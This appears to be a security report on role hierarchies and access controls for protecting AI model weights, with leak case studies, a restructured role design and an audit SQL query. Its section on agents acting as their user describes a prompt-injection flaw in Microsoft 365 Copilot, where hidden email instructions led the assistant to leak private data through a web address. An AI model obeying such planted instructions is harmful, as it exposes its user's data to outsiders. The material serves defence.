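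A Head of Research with permission to read stored files across the whole organisation can open every checkpoint bucket the laboratory has, including any it creates later. No role here inherits from another, so a diagram of the role hierarchy would not reveal the problem. The grant is also easy to justify, perhaps because the head needs to read reports from many projects. The laboratory could avoid the problem by keeping checkpoints in a separate project and granting the head file access only on the projects that hold reports.

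AWS comes closest to having no role hierarchy. Its roles do not inherit from one another, and its user groups cannot contain other groups. If the policies allow it, a user can switch to a role, whose permissions replace their own while they use it. This resembles PostgreSQL with INHERIT off and SET on. Excess access in AWS comes mainly from broad policies, such as one that allows every operation on every storage bucket, and from permission to edit policies. A senior manager may well have such a policy, but someone has to attach it explicitly.

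A company that moves from AWS to Snowflake and follows the usual advice for each could therefore let more people read the same data without deciding to trust anyone more. That risk seems a better reason to inspect the settings than any general view about hierarchies.

### Leaked models and a stolen design

The two leaks that RAND counts provide little evidence about whether inherited access often leads to losses. Meta released LLaMA to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week a download link appeared on the message board 4chan. In January 2024, a compressed version of a Mistral model appeared on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

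Meta and Mistral had both given copies of their weights to people outside the company, and Mistral's leak came from one of those people. Meta never publicly identified who leaked LLaMA, but hundreds of outsiders had a copy or could get one. Neither company's role hierarchy had any documented part in its leak. If partners and customers also have the files, the laboratory's list of staff with checkpoint-read doesn't cover everyone who could leak them.

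The best-documented insider case concerns Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Ding copied text from Google's internal documents into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded more than 1,000 of them to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of the chips into a supercomputer. The trade secrets in the charges did not include model weights.

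According to the indictment, Ding had permission to read confidential information about Google's data centres because his job was to develop software for them. The Wire China, which reported on the trial, calls him a mid-level engineer. When the US Department of Justice announced the verdict, it said that he had "abused his privileged access", but nothing in the published case suggests that he inherited that access from more junior roles.

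The number of others with access is disputed. The indictment states that Google restricted the trade secrets to a subset of employees whose duties related to them. Ding's lawyer told the jury that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents at issue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The Hacker News' *Ex-Google Engineer Convicted for Stealing 2,000 AI Trade Secrets for China Startup* (2026) quotes the lawyer as saying, "Google chose openness over security." The defence wanted to show that Google had not taken reasonable care to keep the documents secret.

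The jury convicted Ding of both theft of trade secrets and economic espionage in January 2026, so it evidently did not accept that the documents were too widely shared to be secrets. The verdict does not show how many people could open them. The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* reports that in August the judge threw out the seven espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, but upheld the seven theft counts. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* gives his sentence as one day less than 12 months, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* notes that he is appealing.

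If the defence's figure is right, the excess was in what nearly everyone could open rather than in what senior staff could. This is the worst kind of mistake to make in a hierarchy. If an administrator at the laboratory assigned checkpoint-read to Research Staff and the other research roles inherited from it, the permission would reach the same 386 people as a mistaken down label in Crampton's scheme, 300 through their own role and 86 through inheritance.

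Seniority did play a small part in concealing the theft. Ding asked his intern to swipe his badge at the office while he was in China, so that he would seem to be at work. According to The Wire China, the intern testified that Ding had not told her he was raising money there, and that swiping badges for colleagues was not unusual. This weakens the earlier argument that a lead who must ask an engineer to open a file will face awkward questions, because a junior colleague may just comply.

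Google also missed what its own records showed. Its system could flag someone whose badge and laptop were in different places, but nobody caught the mismatch. A security employee testified that Ding's copying method had removed details, such as authors' names, that would have helped the monitoring software recognise the documents. The software that tracked uploads and downloads recorded six million events a day. Files as large as weights should be easier to notice, but a company that relies on logs to catch a dishonest reader still takes a risk with each person it gives access.

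Three cases that did not involve inherited access are too few to show that it is safe. Court records and press reports also describe what a person could open, but seldom how the company's roles were linked. An investigator would need the role assignments from the time of the theft to tell inherited access from direct access. The cases do suggest that removing inheritance would leave the more familiar danger of theft by people with direct access. At the laboratory, somebody in Ding's position would be one of the 20 Pretraining Engineers, and would have checkpoint-read with or without a hierarchy.

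### Software that acts as its user

A Research Lead's unused checkpoint-read permission becomes more dangerous if she runs a software agent, a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions. If the agent signs in as her, it also has the permissions she doesn't use. The ANSI standard defines a user as a human being, so it does not separately specify what such a program should inherit.

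An agent may also act on text that its user did not write. In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security described a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using the emails and documents its user can open. An outsider could send the user an email containing hidden instructions. When the user later asked a related question, the assistant could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and put private information into a web address. The user's software loaded that address automatically, which sent the information to the outsider. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

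The data the outsider could obtain depended on what the user could open, so the same email would have been more dangerous in a head of research's inbox than in a new employee's. Terabytes of weights would not fit in a web address, so the greater concern for a laboratory is a coding agent that can run commands on machines connected to checkpoint storage. It could copy a file by mistake or because of instructions in a document it read.

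Suppose each of the 46 people with checkpoint-read runs two such agents under their own account. That adds 92 agents that can read a checkpoint, 40 of them acting for people who have the permission only by inheritance. *Permissions on the Loose* found that almost half the applications it examined had more permissions than they needed, which gives some reason to doubt that developers will limit these agents carefully. But those were ordinary cloud applications, and the evidence on agents that act with their users' permissions is still mostly individual flaws like Copilot's rather than measurements.

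Requiring a lead to activate a junior role first helps less than it does with people. In PostgreSQL, an agent connected as the lead can switch roles with a single command, just as she can. The extra step protects the checkpoint only if it needs something the agent cannot supply, such as a touch on a physical security key, or if the agent has an account of its own with fewer permissions. AWS offers another way, because whoever switches to a role can attach a narrower policy to that session:

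agent's permissions = role's permissions ∩ session policy

If the session policy leaves out checkpoint storage, the agent cannot read a checkpoint even when the lead's role allows it.

A separate account or session name for each agent would also make the logs more useful. If an agent signed in as the lead opens a checkpoint while searching for something else, the log records that she opened it. Someone using the log to decide whether she needs checkpoint-read would then treat the agent's search as evidence that she does.

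## A role structure for research, infrastructure and security staff

The invented laboratory can keep its role hierarchy and still reduce the number of people with standing access to checkpoints from 46 to zero by making four changes. Managers keep most of the permissions they inherit, because the laboratory blocks only those that lead to the weights.

### Four changes

The laboratory starts with the general hierarchy copied from its organisation chart. In this hierarchy, 26 people can read a checkpoint through their own roles, and another 20 can read it only through inheritance.

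The first change puts the 20 engineers and their permission to read checkpoints in a new role, Private Pretraining Engineer, which nobody inherits from. The 15 people above them lose the permission, which leaves 31 people with it.

The second change creates a similar role, Private Storage Operator, for the 6 operators. The 5 Infrastructure Managers lose checkpoint-read, which leaves 26.

The third change separates the stored files from the keys that decrypt them. The training software encrypts each checkpoint before writing it, and a separate service holds the key. The 6 operators can still move, copy and delete the files but can't turn them into a usable model, which leaves 20 people with checkpoint-read. AWS reports that many of its customers want one team to control access to stored data and another to control the encryption keys.

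A laboratory that separated its keys first could skip the second change and go straight from 31 to 20, because the managers would then inherit only the power to handle encrypted files. The private storage role is still worth having. It takes a few minutes to create, whereas moving the keys means changing the training software, and it limits how many people have encrypted copies if a key leaks.

The fourth change replaces standing access with approved grants that expire. Private Pretraining Engineer now carries permission to request a checkpoint, and a Security Reviewer must approve each request. Suppose each of the 20 engineers needs one four-hour grant in a 40-hour week. The average number of people who can open a checkpoint at any moment in working hours is then:

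20 × 4 / 40 = 2

If every engineer needed a grant every day, the average would be 10, so the benefit depends on how much work staff can do through the laboratory's interfaces without opening the file.

| Change | People who can read a checkpoint | Who loses standing access |
|---|---|---|
| None (general hierarchy) | 46 | Nobody |
| Private role for pretraining | 31 | 12 Research Leads, 2 Heads of Research, the Chief Technology Officer |
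| Private role for storage | 26 | 5 Infrastructure Managers |
| Separate decryption keys | 20 | 6 Storage Operators |
| Approved, time-limited grants | About 2 at a time, out of 20 who may ask | 20 Pretraining Engineers |

The list of people who may request access already has 20 names, the most that RAND would allow to copy weights. Adding the three leads who still write code would bring it to 23. To stay within the limit, the laboratory could remove three engineers who only launch jobs, since the software loads the checkpoint for them.

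### The finished structure

The laboratory now has 13 roles. Everyone still has exactly one, and the two original roles that now have private counterparts have no direct members.

| Role | People | Inherits from | Checkpoint permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research Staff | 300 | None | None |
| Pretraining Engineer | 0 | Research Staff | None |
| Private Pretraining Engineer | 20 | Pretraining Engineer | Request a grant |
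| Evaluation Researcher | 40 | Research Staff | None |
| Research Lead | 12 | Pretraining Engineer, Evaluation Researcher | None |
| Head of Research | 2 | Research Lead | None |
| Chief Technology Officer | 1 | Head of Research | None |
| Infrastructure Engineer | 30 | None | None |
| Storage Operator | 0 | None | None |
| Private Storage Operator | 6 | Storage Operator | Move encrypted files |
| Infrastructure Manager | 5 | Infrastructure Engineer, Storage Operator | None |
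| Security Reviewer | 15 | None | Approve requests, read access logs |
| Security Manager | 3 | None | Administer keys, read access logs |

Security staff can see who opened which file, when and for what stated reason, and reviewers can refuse a request. Neither group can open a checkpoint, because the request and the log give them enough information to judge whether someone else should have the file.

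Security Manager is not senior to Security Reviewer in the role hierarchy, although the managers direct the reviewers. If it were, the managers would inherit the permission to approve requests and could also change the rules for the keys. Both roles need access to the logs, so the administrator assigns that permission to each role separately.

The Chief Technology Officer role has no link to the security branch either, because no role may be above both the people who request checkpoints and those who approve them. If an administrator has already added such a link, the laboratory must delete it.

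Nobody may hold more than one of the four roles with checkpoint permissions. In the ANSI standard, a single exclusion rule can forbid all six possible pairs. It consists of the set of roles and a number, here 2, and nobody may hold that many or more roles from the set. The standard's command for creating the rule fails if anyone already breaks it, so the administrator must first resolve any existing conflicts.

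### A query that lists everyone and the reason

To check the structure, the laboratory needs a list of everyone who can read a checkpoint. The standard's review functions start from a user or a role rather than a permission, so none of them directly returns this list. The UserPermissions function also would not show which role supplied the access.

Li and Mao, in *Administration in Role-Based Access Control* (2007), give a formula for everything one user may do. It collects the permissions of each role the user holds and each role junior to it. Turned around, it gives the people authorised for a permission p:

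authorised people for p = { u | (u, r1) ∈ UA, r1 ≥ r2 and (r2, p) ∈ PA, for some roles r1 and r2 }

Suppose the laboratory keeps its assignments in four tables: `user_roles`, `role_links`, `role_permissions` and `grants`, which records approved requests. The following query, written for a PostgreSQL database, applies the formula and adds a reason for each name:

```sql
WITH RECURSIVE reach AS (
    SELECT user_name, role, role AS why
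    FROM user_roles
  UNION ALL
    SELECT reach.user_name, l.junior,
           reach.why || ' > ' || l.junior
    FROM reach
    JOIN role_links AS l ON l.senior = reach.role
)
SELECT reach.user_name, reach.why
FROM reach
JOIN role_permissions AS p ON p.role = reach.role
WHERE p.permission = 'checkpoint-read'
UNION ALL
SELECT user_name, 'grant approved by ' || approver
FROM grants
WHERE starts_at <= now() AND now() < ends_at
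ORDER BY user_name;
```

The first part starts with the roles assigned to each person and follows the links downward one at a time, adding the name of each junior role to the path. It stops when no links remain, which always happens because a role hierarchy has no cycles. The second part keeps only the paths that end at a role with checkpoint-read, and the last part adds anyone with a grant in force.

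Under the original hierarchy, the query returns 46 rows, such as these:

| Person | Why |
|---|---|
| An engineer | Pretraining Engineer |
| A lead | Research Lead > Pretraining Engineer |
| The Chief Technology Officer | Chief Technology Officer > Head of Research > Research Lead > Pretraining Engineer |
| An infrastructure manager | Infrastructure Manager > Storage Operator |

A path with one role means that somebody assigned the access directly, and a longer path means that the person inherited it. A person with two paths appears twice. In a PostgreSQL mailing list thread, Devienne asked for a similar list, showing every path between a user's login and the role that controls some data, and explained that several chains of varying length could connect the two.

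PostgreSQL stores the links between roles in a system table called *pg_auth_members*. According to Crunchy Data's copy of the documentation, the table also records whether each member can grant the role to others. An administrator should include that column, since someone who can grant a role is one step away from using it.

In the finished structure, no role holds checkpoint-read, so the query should return only people with a current grant. The laboratory should also run it for permission to request a grant, which should return 20 people, and for permission to approve one, which should return 15. No one should be on both of these lists.

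Some people can reach a checkpoint without appearing in any of these tables. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns that members of the system:masters group bypass every role check, and that deleting their role assignments does not remove this power. Google Cloud's *Best practices for GKE RBAC*, which covers its managed Kubernetes service, lists the power to attach roles to people or create storage volumes among the common ways to gain further access. The laboratory has to list the people with these powers separately for every system that handles checkpoints.

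### Changes, promotions and reorganisations

The laboratory should run the query after each change to the hierarchy, each promotion and each reorganisation, and compare the result with the previous one. An administrator can test a planned change by first running the query on a copy of the tables.

Changes to the hierarchy are the easiest to check. Suppose a lead complains about losing access and an administrator makes Research Lead senior to Private Pretraining Engineer. The administrator may have had only that lead in mind, but the list of people who may request a grant grows from 20 to 35, and the 15 new rows all contain "Research Lead > Private Pretraining Engineer".

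Mistakes in promotions are harder to catch because they may leave the list unchanged. When an engineer becomes a Research Lead, an administrator should remove him from the Private Pretraining Engineer role, and his row should disappear from the list. If nobody removes him, the row stays, and a comparison with the previous list shows no change. The laboratory could add each person's current job title from its personnel records, so that a reviewer would see a Research Lead on a list of engineers.

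Under the original hierarchy, the promoted engineer would have inherited checkpoint-read as a lead, so removing his old role would not have changed what he could open. Under the new structure, he loses access when he stops doing the work, unless he is a lead who still writes code and somebody decides to keep him on the list.

A promotion can also create a conflict between duties. When a Security Reviewer joins the pretraining team, the exclusion rule blocks her new role, and with it her ability to request checkpoints, until she gives up her approval power.

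Reorganisations can change many people's access at once. Suppose the laboratory merges its evaluation and pretraining teams, and an administrator makes Evaluation Researcher senior to Pretraining Engineer so that the evaluators can use the engineers' ordinary tools. In the original hierarchy, this link would also give the evaluators checkpoint-read, but in the new structure the number of people who may request a checkpoint stays at 20.

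Deleting a role can also leave inherited access in place. *Administrative Scope* (Crampton and Loizou, 2003) proposes a model for managing hierarchies in which deleting a role joins the roles above it directly to those beneath it, so that nobody loses inherited permissions. If the laboratory abolished the Research Lead role, its two heads would become directly senior to Pretraining Engineer. In the original hierarchy, they would keep access to the weights even though the level of management between them and that role had gone.

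If the laboratory instead splits pretraining into two projects, it can keep their checkpoints apart by adding a second private role and one more link.

A reorganisation can create a conflict of interest without changing the role tables. If the security team moved under the Head of Research, the query would return the same names, but the reviewers would be deciding on requests from their own boss's staff. The laboratory therefore needs to compare the lists of requesters and approvers with a current organisation chart.

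Li and Mao propose labelling each role with its organisational unit and letting administrators manage only the roles in certain units. Moving a role to another unit changes who can manage it, and whoever moves it needs authority in both units. The laboratory could use these labels to stop a research administrator from taking over the security roles during a reorganisation.

### A manager who orders someone to fetch a file

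The structure removes checkpoint-read permission from everyone who directs others. However, a Research Lead can still order an engineer to fetch a file, and the engineer may comply, as Ding's intern did.

ANSI says that separating duties makes fraud and major errors impossible without deliberate collusion, and that dividing the work among people with different skills or divergent interests makes collusion less likely. A lead and her engineer are a poor pair by this standard, because the lead judges the engineer's work and may decide whether he is promoted. The Security Reviewer, who reports to someone else, provides the protection.

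The laboratory could require request forms to name the person who wants the result. An engineer acting on an order would then have to name the lead or lie in writing, and a reviewer who sees the lead's name can call to ask why. Limits on how much data can leave the secure environment help even if the engineer and the lead are both dishonest, because the engineer can open the file there but cannot easily give it to the lead.

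### An administrator who can edit roles

Some staff must be able to edit the role tables. Suppose 4 of the 30 Infrastructure Engineers can. Each could add herself to Private Pretraining Engineer, so 24 people hold that role or could give it to themselves. If one of the four were dishonest, she would still need a reviewer's approval, unless she could also edit the list of approvers and add an accomplice or a second account of her own.

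Crampton and Loizou show how to separate managing a role from having its permissions. In one of their examples, Claire can assign people to the project roles beneath her without holding those roles herself. In another, Anne manages a private group of roles and can assign herself to any of them, so the separation is incomplete.

The model also lets a company set a condition for joining a role. The laboratory could require anyone who joins Private Pretraining Engineer to already be authorised for Pretraining Engineer. This would stop a careless administrator from adding someone in another department, but it would not keep out the managers, because a person can meet the condition through inheritance as well as direct assignment. All 15 people in the senior research roles would therefore qualify.

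The private role does have a useful side effect in their model, where a role can control a junior role only if every path upward from the junior role passes through it. Before the change, every path up from Pretraining Engineer went through Research Lead, so the leads could have chosen who joined. The private role adds a path that bypasses Research Lead, so neither the leads nor anyone above them controls Pretraining Engineer any more. The laboratory would have to give that control to a separate administrative role.

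Li and Mao address self-assignment more directly. In their model, adding a person to a role takes two permissions, one over the role and one over the person. An administrator cannot give herself access if she has the second permission over neither her own account nor any role she already holds. They contrast this with the Oracle database in 2007, where only members of a role could manage it.

However, Li and Mao's model still has a security officer role with every administrative permission, and whoever held that role at the laboratory would pose the same problem. The laboratory could require a second person to approve any change to the four roles with checkpoint permissions. Li and Mao want companies to divide administration among many people because one person cannot manage a system with a thousand roles. The laboratory has only 13 roles, so it can let very few people edit them.

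The people who administer the keys have similar power. AWS gives key administrators permission to manage a key but not to decrypt anything with it, and warns that they can change the key's rules to give themselves or others further permissions. In the laboratory, a Security Manager who did this would still need the file from a Storage Operator, who doesn't have the key, so the two would have to work together. Google Cloud offers an automated check that finds anyone who can both administer a key and use it.

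An administrator who makes an unauthorised change will not run the query afterwards, so the laboratory should also run it automatically every night, from an account that the role administrators cannot alter, and send the result to the security team.

### Storage and backup operators

Separating the keys works only if the storage operators never handle a decrypted copy, which depends on where the encryption happens. Google Cloud's *Separation of duties* recommends that, for keys its customers manage themselves, only a service account (an account that belongs to software) should be able to use the key. The storage service then decrypts a file for anyone with permission to read it. An operator with that permission would get the weights without using the key, and the total would still be 26. If the training software encrypts the checkpoint before it reaches storage, the operator gets only the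 encrypted version.

Backups can undo the separation in other ways. A backup of a training server's disk may include a decrypted checkpoint, and a backup of the key service may end up on the same system as the files. Backups made before the change remain readable to anyone who could read them then, so the laboratory must encrypt or destroy them before it can count the 6 operators as having lost access. Changing the key does not protect a copy that somebody has already taken along with the old key.

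The count of 20 also leaves out the Infrastructure Engineers who maintain the training machines. An engineer with full control of a server could probably extract the decrypted weights from its memory. The laboratory could reduce this risk by requiring approval for full control of a training server, as it does for checkpoints.

### A lead with many roles

A role hierarchy does not prevent an administrator from assigning a lead directly to several roles. In this structure, the exclusion rule limits a lead to one of the four roles with checkpoint permissions, so a lead who has joined the engineers' private role cannot also stand in as a storage operator or a reviewer.

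The rule does not cover combinations that nobody thought to forbid. A lead who is also an Infrastructure Engineer might control a server running her own team's model. The laboratory could list everyone with more than one role and ask each person's manager to justify the extra roles. In the structure above, everyone has one role, so the list would start empty and stay short enough to review.

### Upkeep

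The new structure needs slightly more records than the full hierarchy. The count below includes the 50 routine permissions of Research Staff, which both structures share, but excludes the 434 user assignments, which are also the same in both.

| Records to maintain | Full hierarchy | New structure |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | 11 | 13 |
| Links between roles | 8 | 10 |
| Routine permissions | 50 | 50 |
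| Checkpoint permissions | 2 | 6 |
| Exclusion rules | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 71 | 80 |

Nine extra records add negligible work. Approvals take more time, but not much if the engineers rarely need the files. Twenty requests a week at three minutes each take the reviewers an hour in total, or about four minutes per person. Checking the query's output might take ten minutes per change, so 60 promotions, reorganisations and other changes a year would take ten hours.

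These counts leave out the larger tasks of encrypting checkpoints in the training software, building interfaces to replace direct access and keeping a reviewer on call at night. A laboratory without any role hierarchy would have to do these too, because they protect the weights rather than block inheritance.

### A laboratory of 20 people

A laboratory with 20 employees could not copy this structure. The exclusion rule separates four duties: requesting checkpoints, moving encrypted files, approving requests and administering keys. If each duty had two people, so that work could continue when one was ill, the rule would restrict 8 of the 20. Those eight would probably also write the training code and maintain the servers.

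The approver would probably not be independent either. Anthropic is right that a new laboratory can adopt two-party control, in the sense that approval needs only a second employee. But in a company this small, that employee is likely to be a close colleague of the person asking, or to work for her. Approval would still help against a stolen account, because the colleague could ask her whether she had made the request. It would help much less against a founder who wanted a copy of the weights.

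A small laboratory would also struggle to keep its leaders off the access list, since the founders may be the people who train the model. One of them probably opened the company's cloud account and has complete control of it. Google Cloud advises against giving people its broad Owner role, which can both administer keys and decrypt with them. A company cannot delete its AWS account's root user, the login with full control, without deleting the whole account, and AWS discourages using it except in an emergency. Two founders could divide control of the root user by having one keep the password and the other the physical security key needed to sign in.

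The small laboratory has little need for a role hierarchy, because an administrator can assign a few roles directly to 20 people. It can still keep a short list of people who may open checkpoints, set each grant to expire, and require a colleague to approve it. It can also run the query, which would return at most a handful of names, all known to everyone in the company.
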